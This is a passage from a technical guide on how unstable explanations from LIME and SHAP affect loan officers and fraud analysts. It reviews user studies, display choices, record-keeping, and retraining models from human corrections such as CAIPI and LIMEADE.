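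People who saw the charts gave ratings closer to the inaccurate outputs than people who saw no explanation, which was the opposite of the intended effect. They also reported understanding the system better. For accurate outputs, the charts made little difference. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of data collected in 2022, and only about 40% of the participants had ever selected job applicants. Still, it weakens the case for relying on reviewers to catch a bad explanation by checking it against the file.

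People may not read the explanations closely enough to make that check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants first made a prediction alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's suggestion, which usually came with an explanation of which features mattered. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on this second step.

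In one task, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed a normal attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers later said the instruction was too well hidden, and every participant's first answer in that task already matched the AI's suggestion, so they had little reason to keep reading. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, so they weren't simply clicking through.

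Participants took only about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In the hypothetical leak, an officer who agrees with the model that an applicant is risky may therefore never reach the third reason. The officer is more likely to read it if the prediction looks odd, as with the applicant who had good savings and no missed payments.

Text explanations and bar charts held people's attention longest and made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer, but more attention did not reliably lead to better decisions. Among people without AI experience who saw text explanations, 77% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% switched when the reverse was true. Prominent explanations of an unstable list could therefore persuade officers without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

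### What happened with fraud analysts

Most of these participants were volunteers or crowd workers, whereas a loan officer makes such decisions every day. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts approved, declined or escalated real past transactions, 500 in each condition. Each explanation showed the top six features, coloured by whether they pointed towards fraud. Two conditions used fake explanations, which showed either random features or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

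The researchers measured decisions by the share of possible revenue that mistakes would cost. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value and a wrongly blocked purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. All conditions except the first included the model's fraud score:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Transactions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
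| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 5.9% |
| Fraud score, no explanation | 8.9% | 51 | 2.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models | 10.0% | 66 | 2.8% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 2.6% |
| Random features | 9.0% | 56 | 1.2% |
| Irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts much faster. Adding TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations slowed them by about 16 or 14 seconds per decision, respectively, and no explanation method significantly reduced lost revenue or improved accuracy. The analysts reported more confidence with the real explanations than with the score alone, and significantly less with the fake explanations than with the real ones. Their decisions were similar, however, so their opinions changed more than their behaviour, as in Wang and Yin's experiments.

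By contrast, an earlier study with the same retailer and analysts (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, according to Amarasinghe and colleagues. But half of the transactions in the earlier study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one, and analysts in the earlier study could only accept or reject transactions. The earlier study also gave every mistake the same weight, although higher accuracy doesn't always mean less lost revenue. In the later study, the fraud score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% without significantly reducing lost revenue.

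The later study better reflects that retailer's daily work, but its failure to find a significant effect is only weak evidence that explanations make no difference. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions. The analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. That drop could be due to chance, or the explanations could have seriously hurt fraud detection. The analysts also saw the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore such lists.

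Explainer noise is unlikely to be the main reason the explanations failed to help, because TreeSHAP doesn't sample coalitions at random. A repeatable explanation may still not be useful to someone who already has the full record. The analysts could look at addresses, purchase histories and device details, so they had little need for the top six features. By contrast, participants in the student-performance study had few other clues about how the predictions worked, which may be why unstable explanations hurt them.

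For most applications, a loan officer is in a similar position to the analysts. The leak is an exception because the application file won't show that the model treats a branch code as a sign of default. The officer can learn this only from the explanation, so it matters a lot whether the explanation lists branch code.

### When inconsistency works as a warning

An experiment on language models gives a reason to hesitate before hiding the variation in noisy explanations behind a single stable list, even if noisy explanations can mislead reviewers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from ChatGPT that the researchers attributed to a fictional system. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, which gave supporting details but not necessarily an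 account of how the model had reached the answer.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 happened to contradict themselves. In one, the system answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which works out to about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, but 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time, so the contradictions roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

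The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. They occurred in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject correct answers.

A smaller study in the same paper is closer to what happens when a model is rerun. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work with ChatGPT, and some became more careful when it changed its answers. One participant saw it change the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, then checked the individual facts over three more exchanges and reached the correct answer.

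The lender can't assume that a changing list of reasons would work as well as a warning as Brazil's population figures, which directly contradicted the answer. Explainer noise often means only that several features have similar attributions. Hwang and colleagues found unstable rankings even for very confident predictions, so an unstable list may be little help in judging whether the prediction is right.

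Suppose the system flagged unstable explanations and the flag reduced officers' agreement with the model by 13.6 percentage points, the difference in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also that the reduction was the same for correct and incorrect predictions. If the model were right about 80 of every 100 flagged applicants, officers would reject about 3 more wrong predictions and 11 more correct ones. When there are two possible decisions and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, such a flag helps only if the model is wrong about more than half of the flagged applicants.

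Before she introduces a flag, the engineer can check this on past loans, using records without the leak. She can compare the model's error rate on loans with stable explanations to its error rate on loans with unstable ones. If the rates are similar, instability isn't a useful warning about the prediction. Disagreement between retrained models, which selective ensembles measure, is a more direct sign that a prediction is uncertain.

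The display still shouldn't hide all variation. An officer should know when the choice of a third reason was close, because that affects how much they can rely on the list. Averaging several runs doesn't remove a near-tie, so the display has to account for it.

### Ways to display an unstable explanation

For the applicant in the example, the options look like this:

| Display | What the officer sees |
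|---|---|
| One run | Loan size, payment history and either branch code (70%) or application channel (30%) |
| Average of many runs, top three only | Loan size, payment history and branch code |
| Attributions with intervals | Bars for each field, with overlapping ranges for branch code and application channel |
| Near-ties grouped | Loan size and payment history, then branch code and application channel marked "about equal" |
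| Unstable explanation withheld | The prediction alone |

Intervals, such as those from BayesLIME, give the most information but take the most effort to read. The closest user evidence comes from *Show or Suppress?*, in which Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied uncertain inputs, such as a sensor reading with a margin of error. They drew many plausible values for each uncertain input and showed the resulting spread of its attribution as a violin plot, which is widest where values are most common. Seeing the spread helped people understand the system, but it took them longer and did not improve their decisions. People who tolerated uncertainty well made decisions closer to the system's when they saw the spread.

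This isn't direct evidence about explainer noise. A lender could reduce that noise with more runs, but more runs wouldn't make an applicant's estimate of her income more accurate. The extra time is still a concern for any display that officers may read for only a few seconds. Officers may also mistake overlapping ranges for a tie.

Wang, Zhang and Lim instead suppressed attributions to uncertain inputs. They added a penalty to the explainer, or to the model's own training, that shifts attribution towards more reliable inputs. In their example of a wine-quality score, the alcohol measurement had a margin of error of one percentage point. Suppression cut alcohol's attribution from +2.5 to +1.3 and raised sulphur dioxide's from 0.9 to 1.4. People were told about the adjustment and could switch back to the original explanation. Suppression improved trust, confidence and decision quality.

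The lender shouldn't apply that result to explainer noise. A program that penalised fields whose attributions vary between runs might push branch code out of the top three. The model would still rely on the leak, but officers would have no way to see it. Suppression makes more sense when the field's value is doubtful, and even then officers should be able to see the original.

Grouping near-ties suits this applicant better. Every officer would see branch code, instead of 70% of them, and nobody would mistake a near-tie for a firm ranking. The engineer could run the explainer 25 times before an officer opens the file and group two fields unless one ranks above the other in at least, say, 23 runs. If a group straddles the cut-off, she should let the list grow beyond three fields, because choosing only one member of the group would bring back the original problem.

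Grouping has drawbacks too. The officer also sees application channel, a harmless field, and for some applicants the group would be long. For example, the German Credit applicant whom Hwang and colleagues described had six features that reached the top three at least once in five runs. None of the experiments above tested grouping, so the argument for it is based on the arithmetic of near-ties, not on evidence that it improves decisions.

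The fraud analysts did no worse with the score alone, which suggests that withholding an unstable explanation might do little harm. For the lender, however, it has two drawbacks. The first is that it removes explanations where they are most needed. Suppose the system shows a list only if three features each reach the top three in at least four of five runs. For the applicant in the example, it would withhold the explanation 44% of the time, and the reviewer would then have no sign of the leak. On Give Me Some Credit, a rule requiring the same leading feature in all five runs would have withheld about 68% of the FT-Transformer's explanations computed with random backgrounds.

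Reviewers may also take a missing explanation as a reason to doubt the prediction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had not followed the system's answer when it gave no explanation. When the answers came without sources, people agreed with correct ones 67.2% of the time if there was no explanation and 78.2% if there was one. Withholding the list of reasons could therefore lead officers to reject sound predictions. If the lender withholds a list, the screen should show why, for example "The ranking of reasons varies too much to display", and link to the individual runs. The engineer should review those cases separately, since some may involve a hidden fault.

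### Telling reviewers about an update

Stable explanations can change for good reason after a model update, and officers need to know that. Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and giving more insight into why, but they didn't test this.

In both the mushroom and the loan experiments, among participants who had understood the old model, those who perceived more change in the reasons also tended to believe the new model was more accurate. They had no accuracy figures, and they saw the same predictions whichever update they received. A notice containing only the sentence "The model now uses different reasons" could therefore make officers overconfident in the new model.

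For the repaired lending model, a better notice would be: "We corrected branch codes that had changed after borrowers fell behind. Branch code should now appear less often among the main reasons. Please report applications where it still does." The notice should also give the old and new models' accuracy on applications with the correct codes. The engineer should highlight a change in an individual explanation only if it exceeds the noise floor. Otherwise, officers will spend time on differences that changing the seed alone would have produced.

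### Keeping the explanation the reviewer saw

If a rejected applicant complains months later, the lender will want to know why the officer agreed with the model. Rerunning the explainer won't reliably answer that. In the example, a new single run would give a different third reason than the original run did 42% of the time. An auditor who saw branch code in the new list might wrongly blame the officer for ignoring it.

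Saving the seed isn't enough, because it doesn't fix all of KernelSHAP's randomness and a library update can change the default settings. The lender should store the explanation exactly as it appeared, including the order, wording, rounding and any warning. Alongside it, the record should contain:

- the application data and prediction at that moment
- the versions of the model and the explainer, with all settings, seeds and background rows
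- the attributions from every run behind the display, including fields below the cut-off
- the officer's decision, any comment, and whether the officer opened further details.

The system should also reuse the stored explanation when someone reopens the file, unless the application or the model has changed, to prevent confusing differences between visits. The lender should still reduce the noise in an explanation before storing it. If the system creates a new version, it should keep the old one. If officers can correct the model through its explanations, the lender can also use this record to see which list prompted each correction.

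Recording an officer's first decision before they see the prediction would show more clearly when the model changed their mind. But it would also change the task. In Spillner and colleagues' data, people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to switch afterwards, so asking for a first decision could make officers more reluctant to accept correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

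The lender can also use stored runs to test how noise affects its own officers. For each of a set of past applications that the model got wrong because of branch code, the engineer can choose two real runs, one with branch code in the top three and one without. She then shows each officer only one of the two lists, chosen at random, and compares how often officers overrule the model. If they overruled it 10% of the time when the list left out branch code and 20% of the time when the list included it, about 200 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She should also include applications that the model got right, so that officers can't do well by overruling it every time.

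## Using human corrections of explanations to change a model

If an officer overrules a prediction because it relied on branch code, the model doesn't change, and the next applicant at that branch gets the same inflated risk. The lender could instead let its staff mark branch code as irrelevant and retrain the model on those marks, an approach called explanatory interactive learning. Explainer noise does more damage here than in a single review, because people's responses to a misleading explanation go into the training data.

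### How CAIPI works

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced CAIPI, which works with any model and any explainer. (They named it after the caipirinha, which is made with limes, because they used LIME.) It runs in a loop:

1. The program chooses a case, typically one where the current model is uncertain.
2. It shows a person the case, the prediction and a LIME explanation.
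3. The person gives the right answer. If the prediction was right but the explanation includes a feature that shouldn't matter, the person marks that feature.
4. For each marked feature, the program makes $c$ copies of the case with the same label but a different value for that feature. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or one taken from another training example with the same label.
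5. It adds the case and its copies, called counterexamples, to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 1.

When the prediction is wrong, the person corrects only the label.

The lender would have to use past loans, because nobody knows yet whether a new applicant will default. If a loan at an arrears branch defaulted and an officer marks branch code, the copies show the same borrower defaulting at other branches. In a linear model with score $w\cdot x$, two copies that differ only in feature $j$, by $\delta$, get the same score only if $w_j\delta=0$, so the feature's weight must be zero. Teso and Kersting use this argument to explain why the copies help, though their training method enforces equal scores only for copies at the edge of a class.

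The source of the new values matters. Most defaulted loans carry an arrears code, so a code taken from another defaulted loan would usually bring the leak back. Random codes work better, but they dilute the leak without removing it. Suppose the table has 10,000 loans, of which 700 defaulted, and 1,000 carry an arrears code, of which 560 defaulted. The program draws new codes at random from the whole table:

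| Copies added | Default rate at arrears branches | Default rate at other branches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1.6% |
| One of every loan | 32% | 4.3% |
| Five of every loan | 15% | 6.1% |
| Five of each defaulted loan at an arrears branch | 66% | 23% |

If officers correct only the defaults at arrears branches (last row), the default rate there falls from 36 times the rate elsewhere to 3 times. But the added defaults raise the overall rate from 7% to 27%, so the model would overstate everyone's risk.

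A few corrections would barely change the model, since 20 corrections with five copies each add only 100 records to a training set of 10,000. In a thesis on CAIPI, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Slany (2025) uses the term "catastrophic feedback forgetting" for corrections that carry too little weight to affect later predictions.

If the lender already knows about the leak, rebuilding the branch codes is a better repair. Corrections are more useful for faults that staff discover case by case, or for features that nobody can delete as a column, such as a watermark in a photograph.

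### Experiments with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting's main test used 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a small patch in a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

| Copies per training picture | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
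| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

An older method, which penalises the network directly for responding to the patch, reached 85.3% on the test pictures.

The improvement is large, but a program made the corrections by randomising the patch in copies of every training picture. No person marked anything, and LIME did not help choose the corrections. The experiment therefore shows what complete and correct feedback can achieve, which is an upper limit for a loop with a noisy explainer and a busy officer.

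Two other experiments did use LIME in the loop, again with simulated users whose corrections were always correct and complete. In one, small coloured images fitted two rules equally well, so the labels alone couldn't show which to learn. Corrections steered a linear classifier towards the chosen rule if its training favoured using few features, but had little effect otherwise. In the other, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and corrections steadily improved its explanations. The study's only human participants, 17 students, judged whether a model had learned a rule but didn't correct any explanations.

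Slany found in a theoretical analysis that counterexamples make a random forest more likely to change its decisions, but that the change isn't always an improvement. In a simulation, a filter that made no copies of unusual records helped separate useful counterexamples from harmful ones.

### LIMEADE

In *LIMEADE*, Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier work for relying on artificially biased datasets in which one simple tip solves the problem. Their method accepts advice for or against a feature. It finds or generates examples containing the feature, labels them positive or negative according to the advice, gives more weight to those closest to the original case and retrains the model.

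They tested it on 20 image classifiers, each initially trained on only two labelled pictures. Simulated advice improved accuracy by 9.33% on average, compared with 8.21% from adding two more labelled pictures. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice did not significantly improve accuracy. For negative advice, the simulation rejected whichever region LIME ranked first, so another run of LIME could have produced different advice.

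Lee and colleagues also tested a research-paper recommender on 21 people, using a simpler explainer because LIME was too slow. All 21 felt more in control when they could give advice on topics, and 17 trusted the system more, but the recommendations they received were no better. The lender therefore shouldn't take officers' satisfaction with a correction button as evidence that the model has improved.

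### How noise spreads through the loop

Suppose an officer reviews 20 past loans to applicants like the one in the earlier examples. Branch code ranks third in 70% of runs and application channel in 30%. The officer marks whichever appears, because neither seems to have much to do with repayment. On average, branch code gets 14 corrections and application channel gets 6. This can lead to three kinds of error, some of which are easier to repair in later rounds than others.

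**A real fault goes unseen.** Later rounds usually reveal the fault if the explainer shows it often, as it does here. But a fault that appears in 1% of lists has an 82% chance of never appearing in 20 queries. Choosing uncertain cases can make this worse, because a leak tends to make the model confident, so the program may skip the loans that would reveal it. Corrections can also stop too early, because officers no longer see branch code once it drops to fourth place, even though the model still uses it.

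**A feature that the model hardly uses receives needless corrections.** These can do harm because each copy keeps the original loan's values in every field except the marked one. With five copies per correction, the 6 corrections of application channel add 30 records. If the original loans were defaults at arrears branches, all 30 repeat that combination and strengthen the leak. The 14 corrections of branch code add 70 records, about 63 of them with ordinary codes. Later corrections can outweigh the bad copies, but the copies stay in the table until someone removes them.

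**The model learns to ignore a useful feature.** This is the hardest error to repair. Application channel has a small, legitimate effect, but each correction makes the model rely on it less. As its attribution shrinks, it disappears from the lists, so nothing reminds officers that they suppressed it. CAIPI's corrections only mark features as irrelevant, so officers have no direct way to restore one. The original loans still contain the pattern, which limits the damage.

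These counts come from arithmetic, not experiments. The closest recent experiments varied the amount of feedback or the correctness of the explanations rather than the explainer's seed. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trained classifiers on handwritten digits with planted patches, and reduced both the number of pictures and the number of masks marking the irrelevant area. Methods that made the model robust to changes in that area maintained accuracy for the worst-affected group far better than traditional penalties did, so the damage from incomplete feedback depends partly on the training method.

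Incorrect explanations may also prevent people from learning what needs correcting. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions over 20 training trials, with feedback after each. Their average accuracy was reliably above chance from the seventh trial when the explanations were fully correct, but never when they were 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The participants didn't correct the model, so the effect on retraining is unknown.

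### What people say when they correct a model

Real corrections are much less tidy than simulated ones. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to help train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. Of the 36 people in the analysis, 12 saw the model's prediction with a bar chart of its top five features and could comment on the explanation. Each judged 20 cases from an early version of the model and 20 from a late one. The model learned only from their answers about income, and the researchers studied the comments separately.

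The 12 participants left 258 comments, of which 45% contained no usable feedback. The researchers sorted the rest:

| What the comment suggested or addressed | Comments |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing or adding a feature, or reversing its effect | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing features | 12 |
| Considering features in combination | 10 |
| The logic that turns feature weights into a prediction | 6 |
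| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 |

CAIPI's experiments used only one kind of correction, marking a feature as irrelevant. This is part of the second row, which accounts for just a fifth of the usable comments. Most of the other comments were imprecise, such as a request to weight marital status "somewhat less", which doesn't specify how much a program should change the weight.

The feedback was also incomplete. Comments about weights typically mentioned just one feature, and only one participant asked for a feature that wasn't on the chart. This supports the concern that people rarely correct what an explanation leaves out.

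Seeing explanations with the predictions, rather than the predictions alone, helped people who knew the task well to answer more accurately, but it led people with less knowledge to accept more wrong predictions. The final models were about equally accurate with and without explanations, though with only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Explainer noise caused none of these problems, because the model was a logistic regression and the researchers calculated the explanations directly from its coefficients. A LIME explanation would add noise to feedback that is already hard to use.

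### Models that explain themselves

Another way to remove explainer noise from the loop is to replace LIME with a model that produces its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model and let its weights depend on the input. In the simplest form,

$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,x_i,$$

where a neural network calculates the weights $\theta_i(x)$. A penalty during training keeps the weights nearly constant around each applicant, so they behave like the coefficients of a local linear model. The network uses these weights to make the prediction, so there is no separate surrogate to fit and no random sample to draw.

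Teso's *CALIMOCHO* uses human corrections to train networks of this kind. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, classify it as a method that adds corrections to the training objective, whereas CAIPI changes the data. With this method, the lender could penalise the weight on branch code without needing artificial defaults. The evidence is thin because the preliminary experiments used the same synthetic coloured images as CAIPI.

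Explanations would still vary because the loop retrains the model in every round. A participant in Ghai and colleagues' study complained that the weights jumped back and forth for the same job, even though those explanations contained no sampling noise.

### Safeguards for collecting corrections

The lender can start by collecting corrections only on attributions that persist across runs. For the same 20 loans, the average number of corrections would be:

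| Rule for showing a field in third place | Branch code | Application channel |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks third in a single run | 14 | 6 |
| It appears more often than its rival in 10 runs | 18 | 2 |
| It appears in at least 8 of 10 runs | 8 | 0.03 |
| It appears more often than its rival in 25 runs | 19.7 | 0.3 |

The table assumes independent runs and splits ties evenly. The strict rule prevents nearly all needless corrections but also loses almost half of the useful ones, so a majority vote over 25 runs is better if the lender can do that many. No such rule helps if the explainer is biased and usually leaves branch code out. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times per case and kept the features it selected most often, but they didn't compare the resulting models with ones trained on single runs. Repeating runs is a tested way to stabilise explanations, but its benefit for the retrained model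 is inferred.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, the longer version of their paper, Teso and Kersting (2018) also recommend hiding explanations during the first few rounds, when the model is still poor and its explanations may be arbitrarily bad. They didn't test this advice.

When an officer marks branch code, the system should also ask whether branch code should ever affect the predicted risk. If the answer is no, the engineer can check how the lender records the field and repair the whole table. If the officer objects only in this case, a general correction could suppress a useful feature. Some evidence for general feedback comes from EluciDebug, an email classifier that let users change how much a word counted across all messages. According to Teso and colleagues, it helped people adapt the classifier more quickly. EluciDebug used a simple model whose explanations needed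 no random sampling, so it is an inference that general feedback also helps when explanations are unstable.

The lender can also give less weight to corrections of unstable attributions. If each correction is weighted by the share of runs in which the feature appears, the 14 corrections of branch code count as 9.8 and the 6 of application channel as 1.8. The needless share of corrections then falls from 30% to 16%. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to counterexamples from unreliable corrections, but they didn't test this, and weighting by stability is a further inference. Reducing the weight of some corrections conflicts with a design principle described by Teso and colleagues, that a system should always honour feedback because people may otherwise stop giving it. The screen should therefore tell the officer when a correction is waiting for more evidence.

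Testing on held-out data is the best-supported safeguard, provided the data don't contain the fault. In the clothing experiment, corrections lowered training accuracy from 97.8% to between 92% and 94%, while test accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points. The lender's test should again use loans with the codes from the day of the application, and the engineer should keep those loans and their copies out of training.

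*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that guiding one type of gradient explanation during training improved other gradient explanations more reliably than those from methods such as LIME and SHAP. A better-looking explanation is therefore not enough to show that a correction worked.

Finally, officers should be able to undo each correction. The lender can give every correction an identifier, attach that identifier to the resulting copies and link it to the stored explanation that prompted the correction. If the correction proves wrong, the engineer deletes those copies and retrains the model. Teso and colleagues list easy reversal among the principles for such systems. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) offers indirect support. In its study, people adjusted the concepts behind a model's suggested blackjack moves, and those with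 an inaccurate model often reversed their changes. This suggests that people use corrections partly to explore how a model works. We can still only infer that undo would lead to a better lending model.
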